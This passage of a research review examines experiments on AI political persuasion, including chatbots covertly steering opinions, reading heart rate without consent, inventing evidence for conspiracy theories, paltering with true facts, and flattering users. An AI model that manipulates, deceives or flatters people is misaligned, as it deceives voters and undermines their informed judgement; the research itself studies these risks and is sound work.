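If this explanation is right, the experiments measure only the value of knowing things about a voter before the conversation begins. An AI campaigner could learn much of the same information by talking to the voter, so the privacy laws that Fung and Lessig propose would weaken it only slightly. Those laws might do more to hinder it in choosing which voters to approach. In Oregon, the abortion-rights group succeeded partly because it knew from its survey whom to write to, and none of these experiments tests that kind of targeting.

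An AI could also use information that people don't know they are giving. Wei and colleagues had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets discuss their opinions with a chatbot that argued the opposite side. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received their heart rate and pupil size. Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it received these signals than when it didn't. Over the whole study, opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in 53% of the conversations with signals and 26% of those without.

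The study is too small to give a reliable figure. The chatbot that received signals about people's bodily reactions also had extra instructions to work out the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It asked fewer questions, possibly because of those instructions. We can't tell whether it read people's emotions correctly or simply argued more firmly. But using people's bodily reactions without telling them is clearly hidden influence, even if the arguments are sound.

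### Whether persuading with facts can still be manipulation

If AI persuades mainly by giving people information, it may not be manipulating them. The petition experiments offer some support for this. Across 15 versions of the AI, the ones that left people feeling they had learned the most also tended to change opinions the most, with a correlation of 0.87. This is roughly what we would expect if people were responding to reasons.

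But people can feel informed when they aren't. Someone who reads 25 claims in nine minutes can't check them, and may decide that the AI knows more than she does. Padding might impress her as much as good evidence. People also seem to judge the speaker as well as the argument, which is sensible when the speaker may be biased. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics, and it was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased.

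The way an AI chooses its facts is another problem. The reward model in the British experiments selected replies only for their predicted effect on opinion, which is very close to Klenk's definition of manipulation. In the open models, where this selection clearly increased persuasion, it also added about one checkable claim per conversation. So selecting replies this way can make a chatbot more manipulative in Klenk's sense even when it becomes more informative by the researchers' count.

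Even accurate facts can mislead by what they leave out, like the burglary figures in the mayor's race. In these experiments the AI argued only one side, and participants in the British ones gave their new opinions immediately afterwards. Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, points out that the better argument can win only if people can consider reliable information about many positions.

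Researchers could test whether people respond more to the quantity of facts or to their quality by giving one group five strong facts and another group 25 weak ones. If the weak facts changed more minds, quantity would matter more.

### Attachment, flattery and long acquaintance

Short conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot provide little evidence of how persuasive a bot would be if it spent weeks befriending a lonely voter before recommending a candidate. The closest evidence comes from studies of personal advice rather than politics.

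Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations with one group, had a summary of a long survey about each person's life for another, and had no personal information about a third. People felt a little closer to the chatbot each day, at about the same rate in all three groups. They also became more willing to follow its advice.

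Personal data therefore doesn't seem necessary for closeness, which may come simply from talking again the next day. That explanation is less secure than the comparison between groups. Everyone used a chatbot every day, so people's answers could have risen for some other reason, such as getting used to the questions.

On the first day, people were less willing to take advice from the chatbots instructed to personalise. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a new acquaintance already knows so much about them. But people also resisted advice from the chatbot with a memory, which had nothing to remember yet, so the wording of its instructions may be the cause.

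By the end of the week, people in two of the three groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. This could matter in an election if it also applied to politics, because friends are often the ones who would challenge a chatbot's one-sided case. But the researchers didn't measure anything about politics, and people may trust a chatbot on personal matters without trusting it on political ones.

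Akbulut and colleagues describe work by Cheng and others, who found that AI models flatter people more than human advisers do, and that flattering advice made people less inclined to be considerate in a conflict. A campaign's chatbot could praise a voter's judgement and then suggest that someone so sensible would support its candidate. The advice studies don't show whether such flattery would change a vote.

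Longer exposure to an AI may not be enough on its own to change voters' minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) exposed people to an AI's influence for far longer than a survey conversation lasts. But the AI in that study had to hide what it was doing, and a trusted companion would have less to hide if it told its user which candidate it preferred.

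Researchers could measure how much attachment to a chatbot adds to its persuasiveness by giving people either a warm chatbot or a businesslike one for several weeks. If both chatbots then made the same case for a candidate, any difference between the two groups' opinions would come from the relationship. The candidate would probably have to be fictional, because few ethics boards would let researchers encourage lonely people to grow attached to a chatbot in order to change how they vote.

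## Experiments on true and false claims

Participants in the British experiments couldn't check 25 claims during one short conversation, so invented facts might have persuaded them as well as real ones. If so, AI persuasion would be what Scott Alexander calls a symmetric weapon, no more useful to the side that is right than to the side that is wrong. Researchers have checked the claims chatbots made while persuading people, and have had chatbots argue both for and against beliefs that are almost certainly false.

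### How far to trust the fact-checking

Hackenburg and colleagues had too many conversations to check by hand, so they used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 fact-checkable claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the team counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate.

Two professional fact-checkers also scored 198 of the messages. Their average scores agreed well with the AI's, with a correlation of 0.84 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). But all 198 messages came from GPT-4o, an older model, and the AI's checking may work less well on other models' claims.

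Lin and colleagues used a search model from the company Perplexity to score the accuracy of what their chatbots wrote. They tested the model on 207 news articles that three professional fact-checkers had rated. The correlation between the model's ratings and each fact-checker's averaged 0.69, slightly higher than the correlation among the fact-checkers' own ratings (0.62).

Campaign messages are harder to score than news articles because they mix facts with judgements. The Perplexity model gave 25 out of 100 to a paragraph crediting Trump's policies with strong economic growth, on the grounds that the growth had begun under Barack Obama. It gave 100 to a paragraph that praised Harris's integrity and cited polling about women as presidents. It also gave 25 to a paragraph that called Harris's policy positions consistent.

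To look for political bias, Lin and colleagues showed 80 statements and the model's verdicts on them to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. On average, the combined group agreed with every verdict, though only barely for some statements. This is reassuring, but agreeing with a verdict is easier than reaching it independently.

In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested several leading chatbots on claims it was investigating and found many errors, especially about breaking news. Campaigns often argue about recent events, so automated checking is probably least reliable on some of the claims that matter most. Scoring claims one at a time also misses omissions, so the one-sided burglary figure in the mayor's race would score 100.

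### When chatbots became more persuasive, they became less accurate

Overall, 81% of the claims in the British experiments were accurate. The share depended heavily on the model, and Argyle puts likely misinformation at 15% to 40% of claims. Most changes that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on opinion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
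|---|---|---|
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training open models on successful conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |

The instruction to give information, which worked best in those experiments, also made the models' claims less accurate. With it, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. This may be because a model that has to produce more facts runs out of ones it can state accurately.

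The 500 conversations that looked likely to be most persuasive averaged about 22 claims each, 30% of them inaccurate. The average across all conversations was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A person in one of those 500 conversations therefore heard roughly seven false claims and 15 accurate ones, compared with about one false claim and five accurate ones in an average conversation.

Larger open models were more accurate than smaller ones when they had the same conversational training. Among proprietary models, newer and larger ones were not reliably more accurate. The share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4.5, which was released more than two years later.

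### Less accurate claims for candidates on the right

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the AIs arguing for right-wing candidates were less accurate in all three countries, though the gap varied widely.

| Experiment | More accurate AI | Gap on the 0–100 accuracy scale |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Pro-Harris | 22.5 |
| Poland, standard version | Pro-Trzaskowski | 6.3 |
| Canada, standard version | Pro-Carney | About 2 |
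| Massachusetts ballot measure | Neither | No clear difference |

In the team's statistical model, the American accuracy gap shrank from about 35 points in the AI's first message to about nine in its last, mostly because the pro-Trump AI became more accurate.

The gap also appeared with other AI models. The researchers had 12 of them write an opening message to 400 of the American participants, using what those people had written before their conversations. The pro-Trump messages scored about 49 points lower on average. In a commentary on the study quoted by Nature Asia, Vargiu and Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know", "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

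The gap seems to depend more on the particular candidates than on whether they are on the right. If the models simply knew less about conservative positions, we would expect a gap on the ballot measure too, where one AI argued against legalising psychedelics. There was none, and the Canadian gap was small. The scoring of judgements about Trump's character and record may also explain some of the American gap, although the mixed group of Democrats and Republicans found no obvious bias.

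In Canada, the version of the AI that was barred from using facts scored nearly five points lower on accuracy than the standard one, and the gap between the two sides grew to about seven points. An AI that can't cite evidence may fall back on sweeping praise, which a fact-checker can still judge to be wrong.

Being more accurate did not clearly make an AI more persuasive. In Poland, the two AIs were equally persuasive, even though the pro-Nawrocki AI was less accurate.

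### Whether falsehood itself persuades

Inaccurate claims could make an AI more persuasive, or they could be a side effect of making more claims. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert pointed out that neither study had claimed that false information persuades people better. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the idea by telling a large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information. It was no more persuasive than when they told it to give real facts. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all their experiments, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims made the AI more persuasive after they controlled for the total number of claims.

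*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) examined the same question in experiments where people talked with either an AI or a human persuader. It compared 13 groups, such as elite debaters or a particular AI model, by their average number of claims per conversation and the average change in opinion. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between groups (R² = 0.89). The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% (R² = 0.75).

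If people responded only to accurate claims, the number of accurate claims should predict persuasion better than the total number of claims, but it didn't. This comparison isn't decisive, because there were only 13 groups, and those that made the most claims usually also made the highest number of accurate ones. Any fact-checking errors would also make the number of accurate claims a worse predictor without affecting the total.

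More worryingly, participants who had heard mostly false claims were hardly more suspicious than those who had heard none. Participants rated how far they felt that their partner had "lied or made things up", and these ratings had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Squaring that correlation shows that the share of inaccurate claims accounted for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in how deceived people felt. Inaccurate claims were also linked to a feeling of having learned a lot, as strongly as accurate ones were.

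### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Most political issues have true facts on both sides, so they are a poor test of whether true claims persuade people better than false ones. Conspiracy theories are a better test because most of them are false. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo discussed the evidence with 2,190 people who believed such theories. Their belief fell by about 20%, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to newly emerging theories. Although the drop in belief seemed encouraging, neither result shows whether an AI could promote a conspiracy theory just as well.

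*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each person an AI that argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence. In the other, they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. An automated check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

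| AI | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

When allowed to lie, GPT-4o was about equally good at raising and lowering belief, so it did badly on Alexander's test as measured by average belief. It easily passed Stuart Armstrong's test, which an AI fails if it can convince anyone of anything, because most people were far from fully convinced. In the first experiment, 7% of those who heard the case for a theory moved 40 points or more towards it, while 16% of those who heard the case against moved that far away. The truth may therefore have some advantage in producing large changes of mind,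 even when the average effects are equal.

Telling GPT-4o to be truthful cut its ability to promote the theories by nearly two-thirds but hardly affected its ability to argue against them. It became worse at promoting them for two reasons. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to set out accurate information. When it did promote a theory, it was only 64% as effective as the standard version.

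This seems to conflict with the British result that permission to make things up did not help. The difference in subject probably explains why. On a question such as housing policy, an AI can find plenty of true facts for either side, so it has little need to invent any. An AI arguing that the moon landing was faked soon runs out of true facts. If this is right, an honesty rule for campaign chatbots would restrain false claims about events much more than one-sided arguments about policy.

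The truthful AI still raised belief by 4.6 points. Fewer than 6% of its supporting claims were false, so it must have relied mainly on true facts that gave a false impression, which the researchers call paltering. For example, an AI can list real cases of government secrecy and leave the reader to infer another. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find little to correct. Most of the supporting claims in the first two experiments were accurate too. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories still rose by about 11 points.

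The fourth experiment compared leading models from early 2026 with their normal safeguards. Claude, Gemini and Grok usually promoted the theory when told to. GPT-5.2 promoted it in only 21% of conversations and more often argued against it, so belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Companies can evidently build models that resist such instructions, but most had not.

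Of the three models that complied, Claude raised belief in the theories the most, yet it had the smallest share of false claims. About 41% of its claims for the theories were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that making more false claims makes a model more persuasive.

Participants in this experiment also wrote a social media post about the theory, before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The truth had a clear advantage in these posts. The share of people who would post in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it. The share rose by at most nine points, depending on the model, after they heard the case for it, and even that could be chance. People may worry about their reputation when they post,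 but their vote is secret, so the results for private belief are probably a better guide to voting.

All these AIs were instructed to persuade, and the results are more encouraging when people use AI to look things up. In randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that talking with an AI strengthened true beliefs and weakened false ones as much as searching the internet did. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* cites the AI Trials Observatory, a continuing review of trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg began releasing the review in November 2026. We could learn little about elections from a single average over such trials, because the effect depends so much on whether someone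 told the AI to inform, persuade or mislead.

### Warnings, suspicion and corrections

A short warning can make people harder to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can instruct the models to persuade or manipulate. The participants then talked with an AI that tried to change their views. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1, and in the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5.

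Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 59%. Some participants also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this made no clear difference. The warning had no significant effect on people's general trust in AI.

The warning's benefit is real, but its size is less certain than that interval suggests. The 48% is an average of percentage reductions across topics. People without a warning moved 8.4 points on average, and the warning reduced that by 2.1 points, which is only about a quarter. The two calculations probably differ because they weight topics with small and large changes differently. Both figures may also understate the share of real persuasion that the warning prevented. The AI usually argued against people's existing views, so some of the apparent change was probably a drift towards milder answers,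 as in the American election experiment, and a warning can't prevent that drift.

People also read the warning just before the conversation, when they were most likely to remember it. A campaign would have little reason to show a warning unless the law required it.

A warning doesn't necessarily help people tell good arguments from bad. Orchinik and Rand didn't compare truthful AIs with lying ones, and they leave open whether the warning would also weaken useful conversations, such as those that correct false beliefs. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* gives reason to think it might. People resisted ChatGPT because they thought it was biased, although it was correcting economic misconceptions and the researchers had told it not to fabricate evidence or deceive anyone. A party could exploit this by calling every chatbot biased, which would make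 its supporters harder to correct as well as harder to mislead.

Corrections did more to favour the truth. In the conspiracy experiments, everyone who had heard an AI promote a theory then learned that the AI might have misled them and talked with a second AI that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19 points, to about six points below where it had started. In the fourth, people who had heard the case against a theory received the same kind of correction but kept their new doubts.

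But the second AI had advantages that a rival campaign would lack. It had the full transcript and the first AI's instructions, and it spoke to people within minutes.

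## AI against skilled human persuaders, and from opinion to action

Campaigns can already hire people to talk to voters. An AI campaigner would be cheaper, but it would change elections more if it were also more persuasive. Early comparisons couldn't settle whether it would be, because they were too easy on the AI. In the debates about school uniforms and similar questions, GPT-4's human opponents had no financial reason to try hard. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) did use human experts, but it compared written messages, not conversations.

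In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when people chose the answers they argued for. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for on 67.5% of questions, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers (45.7% to 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% to 85.1%). Some quiz takers would have given those answers anyway, but that applies to both kinds of persuader, so the gap between them is still informative.

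Claude's influence faded as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders' did not. Liu and colleagues link the decline to people finding out that the AI was unreliable. Voters would rarely find out so quickly. The human persuaders were ordinary people recruited online, so trained campaign staff might still have done better than Claude.

### A contest with debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, recruited people who persuade others professionally or competitively. This is the same study, under an earlier title, in which people who heard mostly false claims were hardly more suspicious than those who heard none. Its four experiments, three about opinions and one about donations, ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

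In the opinion experiments, participants rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with one of ten policies for Britain, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Software then randomly matched each person with a human or an AI for a text conversation of up to ten turns, after which they rated the policy again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuading AIs, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, were instructed to persuade by giving information, the approach that had worked best when Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight ways to argue.

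The researchers tried to find strong human persuaders and motivate them. They ran a three-week elimination tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let them choose the ten policies by vote. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the typical one had held about 10,000 conversations in the job. The best four performers in each of these three groups won between £250 and £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus of about £8 per conversation, which rose with how persuasive they were relative to the AI.

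| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | Four days' notice, three hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | Three weeks' notice, eight hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
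| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI moved opinion by about 12.9 points on average, roughly one and a half times as much as the debaters did. All four leads were too large to be due to chance. Participants might have exaggerated their change of mind to please their conversation partner, but they could have done that as easily for a human as for an AI, so exaggeration would distort the comparison less than it would distort either effect alone.

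The researchers also found that 48% of people who began opposed to a policy supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group. Some of these people must have started near the middle, where a small shift is enough to change sides.

AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially agreed less with the policy. It was 8.7 points for someone at the lower quartile of initial agreement and 3.7 for someone at the upper quartile. This is probably partly because people who already agree have less room to increase their agreement. The lead was also a little larger among people who knew less about the issue.

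A campaign might need only a few gifted human persuaders, whom group averages could hide, so the researchers estimated each person's effect separately. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, four below the AI's average in those experiments. Each persuader held only about 8 to 25 conversations per experiment, so the statistical model pulls individual estimates towards the group average and could miss someone exceptional. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were clearly above the AI's, but chance alone could easily produce that many.

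Forty-three of the debaters came back for a second experiment after eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and used more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5).

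The AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. (The 6.0 is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it uses only the AI's results from the debaters' own experiment.) The lead fell by more than the debaters improved, so some of the drop seems to come from the AI doing slightly worse.

### An AI that types like a person

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. To find out whether speed and length explained the AI's lead, the second experiment included an AI that waited about as long as a debater before each reply and wrote about as much.

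AI models follow length instructions only loosely, so the researchers reset the target length every day to correct for earlier messages. If the first half of the messages had averaged 60 words, for example, a target of 48 for the second half would bring the overall average back to 54. The AI's messages therefore matched the debaters' in average length, though not message by message.

The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The AI without these limits did 4.2 points better than the slowed one. The researchers randomly assigned people to the fast or slow AI, so this is strong evidence that the AI won by delivering more text faster, rather than by a subtler skill in handling people.

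The test changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show whether a fast AI with short messages would keep its lead. This matters to a campaign because voters who aren't being paid may not read 294 words at a time.

Typing also slowed the debaters down. Their 54 words in 95 seconds is about 34 words a minute, whereas people usually speak at around 150. On the phone or the doorstep, a debater could say four times as much in the same time, while an AI can't speak much faster than a person before the listener loses track. AI's lead might therefore shrink or disappear in speech, where canvassers do most of their work, but nobody has tested this with these debaters. The rules of the chat may have widened the gap too. The researchers blocked pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. Campaign staff who text voters can paste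 in prepared answers.

### Whether more facts explain the lead

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra text matters because of the facts in it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Slowing the AI lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they learned from it by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by just over half as much. Participants also found the slowed AI more human.

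The number of claims predicted persuasion about equally well for the human groups and the AIs. Once the researchers controlled for that number, they found no clear difference in how persuasive humans and AIs were. This fits the idea that the AI persuaded people the same way a good debater does, but made more claims.

But the explanation doesn't fit the slowed AI very well. Coaching had added 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, an increase of 54%, so they must have made between four and five per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and still only tied with them. If only the number of claims mattered, it should have been somewhat more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose better facts or used them at better moments. With the slowed AI included in the calculation, humans are 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, although the interval (−0.1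 to 3.0) just includes zero.

As in the earlier British experiments, nobody varied only the number of claims, so other explanations remain possible. Liu and colleagues explained their quiz results differently, suggesting that AI expresses more conviction than people do. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this on their own conversations and found no support for it.

The contest also can't show whether giving facts was the AI's best approach, since all the AIs in the opinion experiments were told to give them. In the American comparison of four leading models, that kind of instruction nearly halved GPT-5's effect. Some of the AIs that beat the debaters might have been more persuasive with a different instruction.

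If volume explains the AI's lead, that matters for whether the AI was manipulating people. The typical conversation in these experiments lasted 14 minutes, and 37 claims in that time is one every 23 seconds. That is not far from the rate of the imaginary campaigner, who made forty claims about the mayor in ten minutes. The debaters' four or five claims would have been much easier to check. So the AI's lead seems to come from the same volume of claims that makes its case hard to check. Nobody yet knows how much of the lead would remain if people had an evening to look things up.

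### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the participants to answer the same questions again, about ten months after the typical conversation in the first two experiments and five months after the typical one in the canvassers' experiment. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4.

AI's lead had therefore shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. About 15% of AI's original effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans', but both remaining effects were so small that I would put little weight on the difference.

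AI's effect had clearly faded, and so had its advantage.

In the earlier British experiments, well over half of the effect had disappeared after a month, so people probably lose most of it in the first weeks. A conversation in January would then do very little for a vote in November. A conversation in the last two weeks would have less time to fade, but Kalla and Broockman found that voters in general elections are hardest to persuade then. A campaign could also talk to the same voter many times. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this to future research, because their study can't show whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it. They had not preregistered the follow-up.

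### Asking for money

People give up nothing when they change a survey answer, so the fourth experiment asked them for money. The researchers worked with the canvassing firm AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Each participant talked with one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI that discussed a non-political topic. The researchers instructed Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

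In the June version of the paper, Claude raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. The difference was 10.8 pence (interval 6.4 to 15.1). More people donated after talking with Claude, and those who donated gave more.

Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven methods the researchers asked about, including emotional appeals and building up small commitments. Its largest lead was in helping people make a specific plan to give, which nobody had told it to do. It is hard to tell from these ratings what raised the donations, because people who have decided to give may rate their partner highly on everything.

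The canvassers were again working in an unfamiliar way. Their firm's past donors had given about £36 each on average, and someone good at raising gifts like that in person may not be good at raising pennies by text. The researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later and could no longer detect any effect on donations.

### Signing petitions

The British petition experiments, in which the instruction to give facts did worst at getting signatures, tested political action more directly. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people in September 2025 and March 2026. The petitions were real ones from organisations such as Liberty, the Woodland Trust and the Electoral Reform Society. After the conversation, the petition opened in a window, and anyone who wanted to sign had to enter a name and email address, which went to the petition's own website.

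Talking with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. In the first of the two experiments, participants could also donate part of a bonus worth between 50p and £4, or click a button to earn the organisation 3p a click, up to £3. The researchers report sizeable effects on donations too. The AI had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade anyone, so on the hidden-influence account these conversations were manipulative whatever the merits of the cause.

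The researchers also checked whether larger effects on opinion went with larger effects on action, and found no evidence that they did. They concluded that changing people's minds and getting them to act are separate processes that work on different people. Because this finding concerns average effects, an individual who comes to support a petition may still be more likely to sign it. But the AI that changes opinions most in an experiment wouldn't necessarily win the most signatures, let alone the most votes.

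This makes the donation contest more valuable, because it tested action directly instead of inferring it from opinions. In that contest, Claude was told to give facts about what the person's own money would do, rather than about the issue in general. A campaign might do something similar by telling supporters how few votes decided the last election in their district.

### Between these experiments and a vote

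None of these experiments measured voting. People signed petitions or donated within minutes of the conversation, on the same screen, without hearing from a rival persuader first. A voter has to remember the conversation, hear the other side and get to a polling station. Some of the petitions also asked for things few people oppose, such as protecting trees, whereas a candidate almost always has an opponent whom many voters prefer.

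The opinion experiments tested policies, not candidates. If AI outdid human campaigners late in a general election by the same ratio as in these experiments (12.9 to 7.3), it would raise Kalla and Broockman's average effect from 0.13 percentage points to about 0.23, or roughly one voter in 430. The ratio might well be different with candidates, but even a large advantage over people adds little where persuasion barely works. In a primary or a ballot measure, where people move voters by several points, the same ratio would produce a much larger gain. Chen and colleagues' 2025 comparison found that chatbots only matched ordinary campaign advertisements, so an AI that outperforms a person in a text chat won't necessarily outperform the rest of a campaign.

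Participants didn't know whether they were talking to an AI, but a law might require campaigns to tell voters. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this may not make much difference, although a label on a written message is not quite the same as learning that your partner in a long conversation is a machine.

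The human persuaders in the contest were all strangers to the people they tried to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust. Campaigns use such persuaders when they ask supporters to text their friends, and no experiment has yet compared an AI with them.

The participants were also paid volunteers, as in the election experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that the best AIs out-persuade the best available humans in studies like these, but argues that there is no evidence that AI persuades people on that scale elsewhere.

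## Persuasion by the assistants people use every day

In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa with people who had asked it about baseball or sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed almost at once, so the messages probably changed few minds. But a provider that wanted to help a candidate could be subtler and have its chatbot raise a political subject only when the conversation was already close to it.

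Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla, who also worked on the canvassing studies, tested the subtler approach in a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They measured how often hidden messages reached people and how the messages affected those who received them.

### An assistant with a hidden instruction

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The assistant they built worked much like ChatGPT, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, or on Claude Sonnet 5 for anyone who switched to the more advanced option. People who already used another assistant could import a summary of their preferences. For four weeks the researchers paid participants to use their assistant for tasks such as planning trips and looking up economic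 data, and participants' trust in it rose slightly.

On 4 August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups:

- For 1,422 people, the assistant spent the next eight weeks covertly arguing against their own view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone without conditions.
- Another 1,106 people, the control group, used the assistant without the hidden instruction.
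- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant. At the end they had one conversation about basic income with a chatbot that made no secret of trying to change their minds.

Under the hidden instruction, the assistant watched for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. It could then add a sentence or two supporting its side, at most once per conversation, but could not bring up the subject without an opening. A second AI model checked whether each mention sounded forced. If a closing paragraph failed this check, the system deleted it before the user saw it.

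Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it should have been an easy subject. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians from both parties have backed similar ideas, and it comes up naturally when people talk about work. AI companies also have a plausible reason to promote it, as an answer to unemployment caused by AI.

### One conversation against eight weeks

The final survey had three questions about basic income, each answered on a five-point scale. The table shows how far people moved towards the side the AI argued for, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last row is for one of these questions, on paying every adult $1,500 a month, treated as a yes-or-no vote.

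| Measure | Eight weeks of covert steering | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| All three questions (standard deviations) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| All three questions (points on the five-point scale) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The 1-point estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 0.034 is borderline, and Velez and colleagues call it statistically significant because they had registered a one-sided test, which looks only for movement in the intended direction. Their weekly surveys, which asked one of the three questions, detected no movement in any of seven weeks. If the effect is real, it is about the size that Coppock and colleagues found for a single campaign advertisement.

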